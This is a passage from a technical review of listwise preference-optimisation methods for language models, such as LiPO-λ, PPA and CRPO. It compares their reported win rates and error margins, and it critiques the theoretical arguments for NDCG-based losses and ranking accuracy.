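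None of the gaps on the reward models or AlpacaEval is larger than its unpaired error margin. The consistent order across the three policies is also only weak evidence, because two equally good methods would finish in the same order all three times in one case out of four. The AlpacaEval leads may partly reflect length, since the LiPO-λ policies produced longer responses than the all-pairs DPO policies. The safest reading is that this rerun neither reproduced a general advantage for LiPO-λ nor found a disadvantage.

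β affects this comparison as well. With Qwen2-0.5B under the pair-preference judge, LiPO-λ trails all-pairs DPO by 6.66 points at a β of 0.01, by 1.35 at 0.05 and by 1.52 at 0.1, then leads by 1.60 at 0.5. With Mistral-7B it leads on all three main measures at 0.1, by 1.60, 0.10 and 3.36 points, but trails under both reward models at 0.05.

The loss is not an obvious cause of the different outcomes. Zhao and colleagues' formula divides by the number of pairs, which is always 28 for eight responses, and otherwise matches LiPO-λ. But the experiments differ in several other ways:

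- Liu and colleagues trained T5 models on summaries and dialogue, while Zhao and colleagues trained newer chat models on general instructions.
- The LiPO policies learned from their own samples, and the PPA policies from other models' responses.
- The LiPO labels were average probabilities of winning within the list. The PPA labels were ArmoRM's absolute scores.
- Liu and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest win rate under the reward model. The PPA settings for the two larger policies list a single pass through the data.
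- The opponent was a reference text in one study and the SFT model's response in the other.

The type of label deserves more attention because LiPO-λ uses the gaps between labels. Average win probabilities have a mean of 0.5 in every list, and they spread out whenever the reward model predicts the order with high confidence. Absolute scores can be close together even when the order is clear. When they are used as labels, lists with widely spread scores dominate training, and lists with small but reliable differences have little effect.

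The DRPO study supports this explanation, though not conclusively. Zhou and colleagues also ran LiPO-λ and all-pairs DPO as baselines for their own method, but they labelled responses by average probability of winning, as Liu and colleagues did. LiPO-λ beat all-pairs DPO in all four main comparisons. Under the reward model, it led by 8.0 points with the 0.5B policy and 6.6 with the 1.8B policy. If the test had 512 prompts, as the scores suggest, both leads are just outside the unpaired margins of about 6.1 and 5.6 points. Under GPT-4, it led by 1.7 and 6.8 points respectively.

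One rerun favours LiPO-λ and the other has mixed results. The two studies used different training data, policies and judges as well as different labels, so it is unclear from these results how much the labels mattered. Training LiPO-λ on the same responses with each kind of label would test this directly.

PPA and DRPO have less outside evidence. Neither the PPA paper nor the DRPO preprint includes the other's method as a baseline.

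### A cross-lingual test of lambda weights

In 2026, Lee and colleagues applied lambda weights to a different problem, teaching a model to answer well in languages other than English. For each prompt in the target language, their method, Cross-lingual Ranking Preference Optimization (CRPO), uses a preferred and a rejected response in that language, plus the English versions of both. It ranks the four from best to worst: preferred in the target language, preferred in English, rejected in the target language, rejected in English.

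Instead of LiPO-λ's weights, its main experiments use the later version from Wang and colleagues, which is based on how many places apart two responses are. The gains are also set by hand, at 9, 7, 5 and 4. The ranking loss makes up only 20% of the total, and the other 80% is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred response in the target language.

The DPO baseline includes the same fine-tuning term. For each prompt, in English or the target language, it compares the two responses in that language. All methods were trained on the same 2,700 or so UltraFeedback examples, which GPT-5 translated into each language. GPT-5 also judged the outputs on a multilingual version of AlpacaEval. The table shows CRPO's lead over the DPO baseline in length-controlled win rate against the SFT model.

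| Policy | Chinese | Indonesian | Korean | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.4 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.2 | 8.7 | 3.5 | 15.6 | 19.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2 | 10.8 | 11.4 | 22.8 | 24.1 |

CRPO leads in all 15 cases, by a median of 8.7 points. In raw win rate, 12 of the 15 leads are larger than the unpaired error margin of about 4.8 points. These results are much stronger than PPA's, even after allowing for the developers' interest in promoting their own method.

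These results are weaker evidence about the loss, however. CRPO compares four responses for each target-language prompt and DPO only two, so the method changes the training signal as well as the weighting. The largest leads are also due in large part to a failing baseline. In Swahili and Bengali, DPO's win rate is below 50% with every policy, which means that the judge preferred the model from before preference training.

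A fairer baseline would weight all six pairs of the same four responses equally, which amounts to all-pairs DPO. Lee and colleagues ran this test and report that equal weights did notably worse than each of three lambda-weighting schemes, including the one LiPO-λ uses. They plot the results without printing the values, so the size of the benefit is hard to state. The test still comes closer than the main table to isolating the effect of the weights.

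Their explanation is that equal weights bias the model towards English, and the judge penalises answers in the wrong language. This makes some sense, because with equal weights the preferred English response wins two of its three comparisons, so training makes it more likely. At the start of training, the net push towards that response is a third of the push towards the top one. But the weights in the main experiments reduce that only to about a quarter, assuming the model already ranks the four responses correctly, so English bias may not be the whole explanation. If English bias does explain most of the benefit, the result would have little relevance to ordinary training in one language.

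English prompts provide a partial check, since English is the correct language for the answers. On these prompts, CRPO's median length-controlled lead over DPO is 3.0 points, about a third of its lead in the target languages. DPO is ahead in three of the 15 cases, and its largest lead is 10.7 points, for the Mistral-7B model trained with Chinese data.

The hand-set gains also contribute to some of CRPO's narrower wins. The usual exponential formula gives gains of 7, 3, 1 and 0. With Llama-3-8B, using those instead would cut CRPO's raw lead over DPO from 2.0 points to 0.1 in Chinese and from 2.9 to 0.5 in Korean, but increase it from 15.2 to 19.5 in Swahili. Lee and colleagues compared the gains on the same benchmark used for their main results, so the concern about choosing settings by final score applies too.

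### Later comparisons with Plackett–Luce losses

Two other papers that build on this literature mainly test Plackett–Luce losses, which learn from a full ranking without using NDCG. Their results are useful for judging listwise training in general but don't settle whether NDCG helps.

In *HPS*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) propose Hard Preference Sampling, which trains the model to prefer the best response over one other, usually a close competitor. They give the formula for LiPO-λ and describe it as computationally demanding, but their main results compare their own loss with single-pair DPO and Plackett–Luce DPO. They used Llama3-8B as the policy and generated 100 extra responses for each prompt.

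Training on multiple responses with the Plackett–Luce loss did no better than single-pair DPO. On Anthropic's dialogue data, its outputs averaged 0.430 on the ArmoRM reward model, compared with 0.431 for single-pair DPO. In a study with 20 human raters and 30 prompts, it scored 3.69 out of 5, while single-pair DPO scored 3.82. Training took about 168 hours with Plackett–Luce losses and 63 with single-pair losses.

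Hard Preference Sampling itself scored 3.93 with the human raters and 0.430 under ArmoRM. Zou and colleagues base their main claim on a different measure, the gap in implicit reward between preferred and rejected responses. Their loss is designed to widen that gap, so a wider gap is weaker evidence of better responses than a judge's verdict is. In a separate comparison, the language model Qwen2.5-72B rated their method better than single-pair DPO on 58.7% of the dialogue prompts and worse on 13.6%, with ties on the rest.

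The second paper, *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), modifies the Plackett–Luce loss so that it also performs acceptably if the ranking is wrong. A parameter ρ sets how much weight the loss gives to the worst possible ranking. The main experiments compare this loss with the ordinary Plackett–Luce loss and with pairwise methods, but not with any NDCG-based or lambda-weighted loss.

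The study did test longer lists in online training, where the unmodified loss did about equally well with two responses and four. As scored by the reward model, the trained Qwen3-0.6B beat the SFT model on 61.7% of prompts in both cases. For Qwen3-8B, the win rate was 65.6% with four responses and 67.2% with two.

These results are too noisy to separate close methods. The percentages match whole numbers of wins out of 256, so the difference between any two has an unpaired margin of error of about 8 points. With two responses per prompt, the smaller model's win rate was 61.7% at ρ = 0, 62.9% at ρ = 0.02 and 56.2% at ρ = 0.05, and its average reward gains were 252, 333 and 189 respectively. Wu and colleagues conclude that ρ needs tuning, but random variation between runs could produce a similar pattern.

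## Whether better ranking explains the higher win rates

Small, noisy leads are easier to believe when there is a good reason to expect them. In the final PPA paper, Zhao and colleagues argue that an NDCG-based loss teaches a model to order responses correctly more often than a pairwise loss does, and that this makes the model better. This explanation came after most of the results. In the abstract of the 2024 preprint, they credited PPA's use of the relative quality of the responses and did not mention ranking accuracy.

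Better ranking can explain the higher win rates only if NDCG-based training improves how a model orders responses and models that order responses better also write better ones.

### Ranking responses and writing them

Ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher probability. Both responses in a pair already exist, so the model doesn't have to generate any text for researchers to measure it. A win rate depends on the responses the model generates, which may resemble neither response in the pair.

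Suppose a model can give only three answers to a prompt. A judge prefers answer A to a fixed opponent's answer 80% of the time, B 40% and C 10%. The training data contain only A and B.

| | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 40% | 30% | 43% |
| After training | 25% | 15% | 60% | 32% |

Training put A and B in the right order and, with β at 0.1, lowered the DPO loss from 0.693 to 0.654. An NDCG loss calculated on A and B would also have improved. But the win rate dropped by 11 points because most of the probability went to C.

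Zhang and Ranganath (2025) generalise this in *Preference learning made easy*. They prove that the only measures of a model that respect both the judge's preferences and how often the model produces each response are forms of win rate. Ranking accuracy fails the second condition, since the model may be very unlikely to write the responses in the test pairs. They also prove that a model with a lower DPO loss can have a lower win rate, and extend the argument to other methods that train directly on a fixed set of responses, as LiPO-λ, PPA and DRPO do.

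### How well preference-tuned models rank

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that several widely used models had ranking accuracies below 60% on common preference datasets. The table shows their results on the AlpacaFarm validation set. The "ideal" columns give the median accuracy, over a range of β values, that perfect training on the true human preferences would produce.

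| Model | Accuracy, whole response | Ideal | Accuracy, average per token | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

Accuracies of 40% to 42% are worse than guessing. Length is probably part of the reason, because people tend to prefer longer responses, which have lower total probabilities. Averaging over tokens removes this effect, but the models then do only slightly better than chance.

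The ideal figures come from the exact solution to the DPO objective. If a share α of people prefer response y_w to response y_l, the perfectly trained policy satisfies

π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x) = [π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] × [α / (1 − α)]^(1/β).

With α at 75% and β at 0.1, the last factor is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Perfect training would therefore reverse the order of this pair even if the reference model gave the worse response 50,000 times the probability of the better one.

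Real training stops far short of this. If the reference model gives the worse response a log-probability higher by c, DPO corrects the order only when the loss on that pair falls to −log σ(βc) or below. With β at 0.1, the loss must fall to 0.313 when c is 10 and to 0.049 when c is 30. A gap of 30 is not extreme, since two 200-token responses reach it if their log-probabilities differ by an average of 0.15 per token. Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data and checked 1,000 of the training pairs. At the point of lowest validation loss, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it had originally ordered wrongly. Most of the fall in the loss came from widening the gap on pairs already in the right order.

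So there is room for a loss that ranks better, but whether it would also raise win rates depends on how far the model moves from the reference model. Chen and colleagues tracked ranking accuracy and win rate during DPO training, with GPT-4 judging 500 responses. The two rose together at first. Once the model's weights had moved far enough from the reference model's, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. In a second experiment, which varied the reference model's influence on the loss, the two measures similarly moved together when that influence was strong.

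This is a problem for the ranking explanation. Correcting a pair that the reference model gets badly wrong takes a large change in the policy, and ranking accuracy stops predicting win rate when the policy changes a lot. Zhao and colleagues cite this work and call ranking accuracy a crucial metric for evaluating a policy, but Chen and colleagues explicitly do not recommend it as a measure of model quality.

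### PPA's argument about the DPO loss

Zhao and colleagues give two mathematical reasons to expect better ranking from NDCG. The first is an example with three responses, whose implicit rewards are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6. The last two responses are in the wrong order, but the all-pairs DPO loss is 0.662, which is still below log 2 (0.693).

This shows that a loss below log 2 does not guarantee the correct order, though it does not show that minimising the loss produces a wrong one. Each pair in the wrong order adds at least log 2 to the total loss, and every other pair adds a positive amount. If the average loss is below log 2 divided by the number of pairs, every pair must therefore be in the right order. This threshold is 0.231 for three responses and 0.025 for eight.

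PPA offers no better guarantee in practice, because it trains on a smoothed version of NDCG. An exact NDCG of 1 means the order is right, provided the labels all differ, but a wrong order can have a higher smoothed NDCG than a right one. For example, with responses A, B and C labelled 1, 0.5 and 0 and a temperature of 1, implicit rewards of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 give the right order and a smoothed NDCG of 0.82. Rewards of 10, 5 and 5.1 wrongly put C above B, but give a smoothed NDCG of 0.98.

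PPA also sorts responses by a different quantity from the one ranking accuracy uses. Like DPO, it sorts by implicit reward, so exact NDCG reaches 1 as soon as each response has gained slightly more probability than the one ranked below it. The probabilities themselves could still be in the reference model's order, so a high NDCG does not guarantee high ranking accuracy.

### PPA's argument about rank flips

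The second argument is that an NDCG-based method produces more "successful rank flips" than DPO. These are pairs that the reference model orders wrongly and the trained model orders correctly. Zhao and colleagues try to prove this. They assume that the reference model's log-ratio for a pair (the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the other) is normally distributed with mean zero, and that training adds an independent, normally distributed gain.

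The result depends on the paper's assumptions about this gain. The paper assumes that the gain from the NDCG method has a smaller average and spread than the gain from DPO, and is more likely to be positive. Its reasoning is that DPO maximises the average gain and tolerates some negative ones, while the NDCG method only tries to make as many gains as possible positive.

For a given average margin, DPO's loss is higher when the margins are more spread out, so that description fits it poorly. If two pairs both have an implicit-reward margin of 1, the average loss is 0.313. If the margins are 3 and −1, it is 0.681.

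Even with these assumptions, the conclusion does not follow. A wrongly ranked pair flips to the correct order only if the gain is larger than the reference model's error, so small gains, even reliable ones, correct only small errors. The comparison of gains below assumes that the reference log-ratio has a standard deviation of 1.

| | Average gain | Standard deviation | Chance of a positive gain | Wrong pairs corrected |
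|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG method | 0.5 | 0.25 | 98% | 37% |
| DPO | 2 | 2 | 84% | 72% |

Every assumption in the proof holds, yet DPO corrects about twice as many pairs. The mistake is in the last step, which divides both the gain and the reference model's error by the standard deviation of the gain. A smaller standard deviation makes the error larger after division, and the proof leaves out this effect.

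The measured flips are separate evidence in PPA's favour. Zhao and colleagues plot the share of successful flips during training for PPA, DPO and LiPO-λ. PPA's share is the highest, including at the steps where all three losses have converged. Whether a pair flips depends heavily on how wrong the reference model was, as it did in the experiments of Chen and colleagues.

These plots are the main support for the claim that PPA has higher ranking accuracy, but they show successful flips, and ranking accuracy also depends on how many pairs go from right to wrong during training. A method could produce more flips simply by moving the policy further from the reference model, though that would go against the theory, in which the NDCG method makes the smaller changes. Comparing the methods at equal distance from the reference model would help show whether the extra flips come from better ordering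 or larger movement.

### Which parts of the lambda weight matter

Ablations, which remove or replace one part of a method at a time, test the role of NDCG more directly. Liu and colleagues compared the full lambda weight in LiPO-λ with three simpler versions. If responses A, B and C above were ranked correctly, the weights would be as follows.

| Version | A against B | B against C | A against C |
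|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (all-pairs DPO) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Discount only | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Gain only | 0.59 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Gain × discount (LiPO-λ) | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The full weight gave the highest win rates on both summarisation and dialogue. Differences in overall scale are unlikely to explain this, because Liu and colleagues trained with Adafactor, an optimiser that largely cancels them. They conclude that optimising a well-founded ranking metric requires both parts of the weight.

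This is the best evidence in the three studies that the form of DCG matters. But the full weight is also the most uneven of the four, with A against C counting ten times as much as B against C. A formula unrelated to DCG that also used both the labels and the ranks might work equally well, but the ablation did not test one. The advantage over constant weights also did not appear in the PPA paper's reward-model results, where LiPO-λ trailed all-pairs DPO with every policy.

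### Gain, discount and scaling in PPA

Zhao and colleagues tested the parts of PPA on Qwen2-0.5B. The table gives win rates against the SFT model. For comparison, all-pairs DPO scored 63.82% and 60.54%.

| Version of PPA | Pair-preference | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.25 | 61.36 |
| Label itself as the gain | 63.49 | 61.28 |
| Discount of 1/√rank | 63.16 | 60.19 |
| Discount of 1/rank | 62.78 | 59.76 |
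| Discount of 1/rank² | 62.47 | 60.19 |
| No Sinkhorn scaling | 57.32 | 56.20 |

Changing the gain made little difference, and Zhao and colleagues infer that the gain only needs to put the responses in the right order. The test does not establish this, because the standard gain is almost the same as the label when labels run from 0 to 1. Testing a gain based only on each response's rank, such as eight equally spaced values, would show whether the distances between labels matter.

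The drops of 1.1 to 1.8 points for the three alternative discounts are within the unpaired margin of error of about 3 points. Zhou and colleagues found a similarly weak effect in DRPO, where one of the three alternative discounts beat the standard one.

Removing Sinkhorn scaling was the only change with a clear effect. It cut the win rate by 6.93 points under the pair-preference judge and 5.16 under ArmoRM. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to the uneven column sums that the scaling corrects.

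A small example suggests that, without Sinkhorn scaling, training can even push the best response back towards the rest while the scores are close together. If responses A, B and C all have implicit rewards of zero, the smoothed NDCG is 0.796. Raising the reward of A, the best response, to 0.1 should increase the NDCG. It rises to 0.810 with Sinkhorn scaling but falls to 0.782 without it. The distance term in NeuralSort causes this fall because it lowers a response's share of every rank as its score moves away from the others. Sinkhorn scaling cancels this term.

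The 7-point drop therefore shows that PPA needs a properly working soft sort. It provides little evidence about whether NDCG is the right metric to calculate from that sort, because a different ranking metric built on the same matrix would have the same problem.

### Closer approximations to NDCG

Zhao and colleagues found that lowering PPA's temperature from its standard value of 1 brought the smoothed score closer to exact NDCG but reduced the win rate. Very high temperatures also did worse. If PPA's advantage came from optimising NDCG, the closer approximation at lower temperatures should have worked better.

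One proposed explanation is that a closer approximation to NDCG brings back the flat stretches of the exact metric, where the gradient is zero and the model learns nothing. The table shows how temperature affects the gradient for a list of two responses, up to a constant. In the last column, the worse response has an implicit reward 0.5 units higher than the better one.

| Temperature | Gradient at a tie | Gradient for the wrong order |
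|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.066 |
| 0.01 | 25 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |

At a temperature of 1, training corrects the mistake almost as strongly as it separates two tied responses. At 0.01, it leaves the mistake uncorrected and makes very large updates for any two responses with nearly equal scores. Zhao and colleagues describe the gradients at low temperatures as spiky and discontinuous.

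Their other explanation is that many lists contain several good responses with similar labels, and enforcing a strict order among them can make some of them less likely. This fits poorly with the claim that PPA wins by ordering responses more accurately, since it implies that too strict an order does harm. But a low temperature might not produce a better order, because wrongly ordered pairs on a flat stretch stay wrong. Measuring ranking accuracy at each temperature would settle this.

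The temperature results can also be read as an effect of β, because lowering PPA's temperature is equivalent to raising β. The published win rates under the pair-preference judge for different values of β therefore quantify the effect of temperature.

| β | Equivalent PPA temperature at β = 0.1 | PPA | ApproxNDCG | All-pairs DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 59.58 | 55.56 | 61.18 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 63.92 | 58.66 | 62.12 |
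| 0.1 | 1 | 64.25 | 61.46 | 63.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 58.41 | 58.71 | 56.12 |

Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 brings both NDCG losses closer to the true metric but lowers their win rates, by 5.84 points for PPA and 2.75 for ApproxNDCG. The win rate of all-pairs DPO, which doesn't approximate any metric, also falls, by 7.70 points. Flat regions may therefore not explain all of PPA's decline at low temperatures. With a high β, the policy needs to change less to reach a given margin, which could lower the win rates of all three methods.

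### Smooth weighting or NDCG

These results fit a more modest explanation: a smooth loss that uses the whole list and its labels helps somewhat, and NDCG is one convenient way to build such a loss. ApproxNDCG targets the same metric as PPA but scores below all-pairs DPO under both reward models. PPA performs best at a temperature where its loss only loosely approximates NDCG.

The main evidence on the other side is that the standard form of NDCG did best in both the PPA and LiPO ablations. The PPA result is weak support. PPA compared six versions (the standard one, the four alternative gains and discounts in the table, and the top-four version), so the standard one would come first one time in six even if all were equally good. The team had also tuned β and the temperature for the standard version. The LiPO result is stronger because the same ordering appeared on two tasks.

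Win rates may depend more on how easily a loss can be optimised than on what it is designed to optimise. Zhang and Ranganath trained models with reinforcement learning in 72 settings, varying the form of the win-rate objective, β, the dataset and the source of the preference estimates. None of the objectives was consistently best. How far training reduced the loss was a better predictor of the final win rate than β, the form of the objective or the source of the estimates. In most settings on Anthropic's dialogue data, models trained with the judge's true preferences did worse than models trained with a learned reward model. For one form of the objective, with β at 0.001, the win rates were 42.0% with the true preferences and 70.5% with the learned reward model. These were not ranking losses, so the comparison with PPA is indirect, but the results show that a theoretically better objective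 can produce a worse model.

A simple control would separate the two explanations. It would maximise the sum, over all pairs, of σ(s_i − s_j) times the difference in gain, without ranks or discounts. For lists of two, this is equivalent to PPA except for the weight each prompt receives. For longer lists, it starts training by pushing the responses' scores in the same proportions as PPA. None of the three studies includes this control. If it matched PPA's win rates on lists of eight, the ranking metric would be unnecessary.
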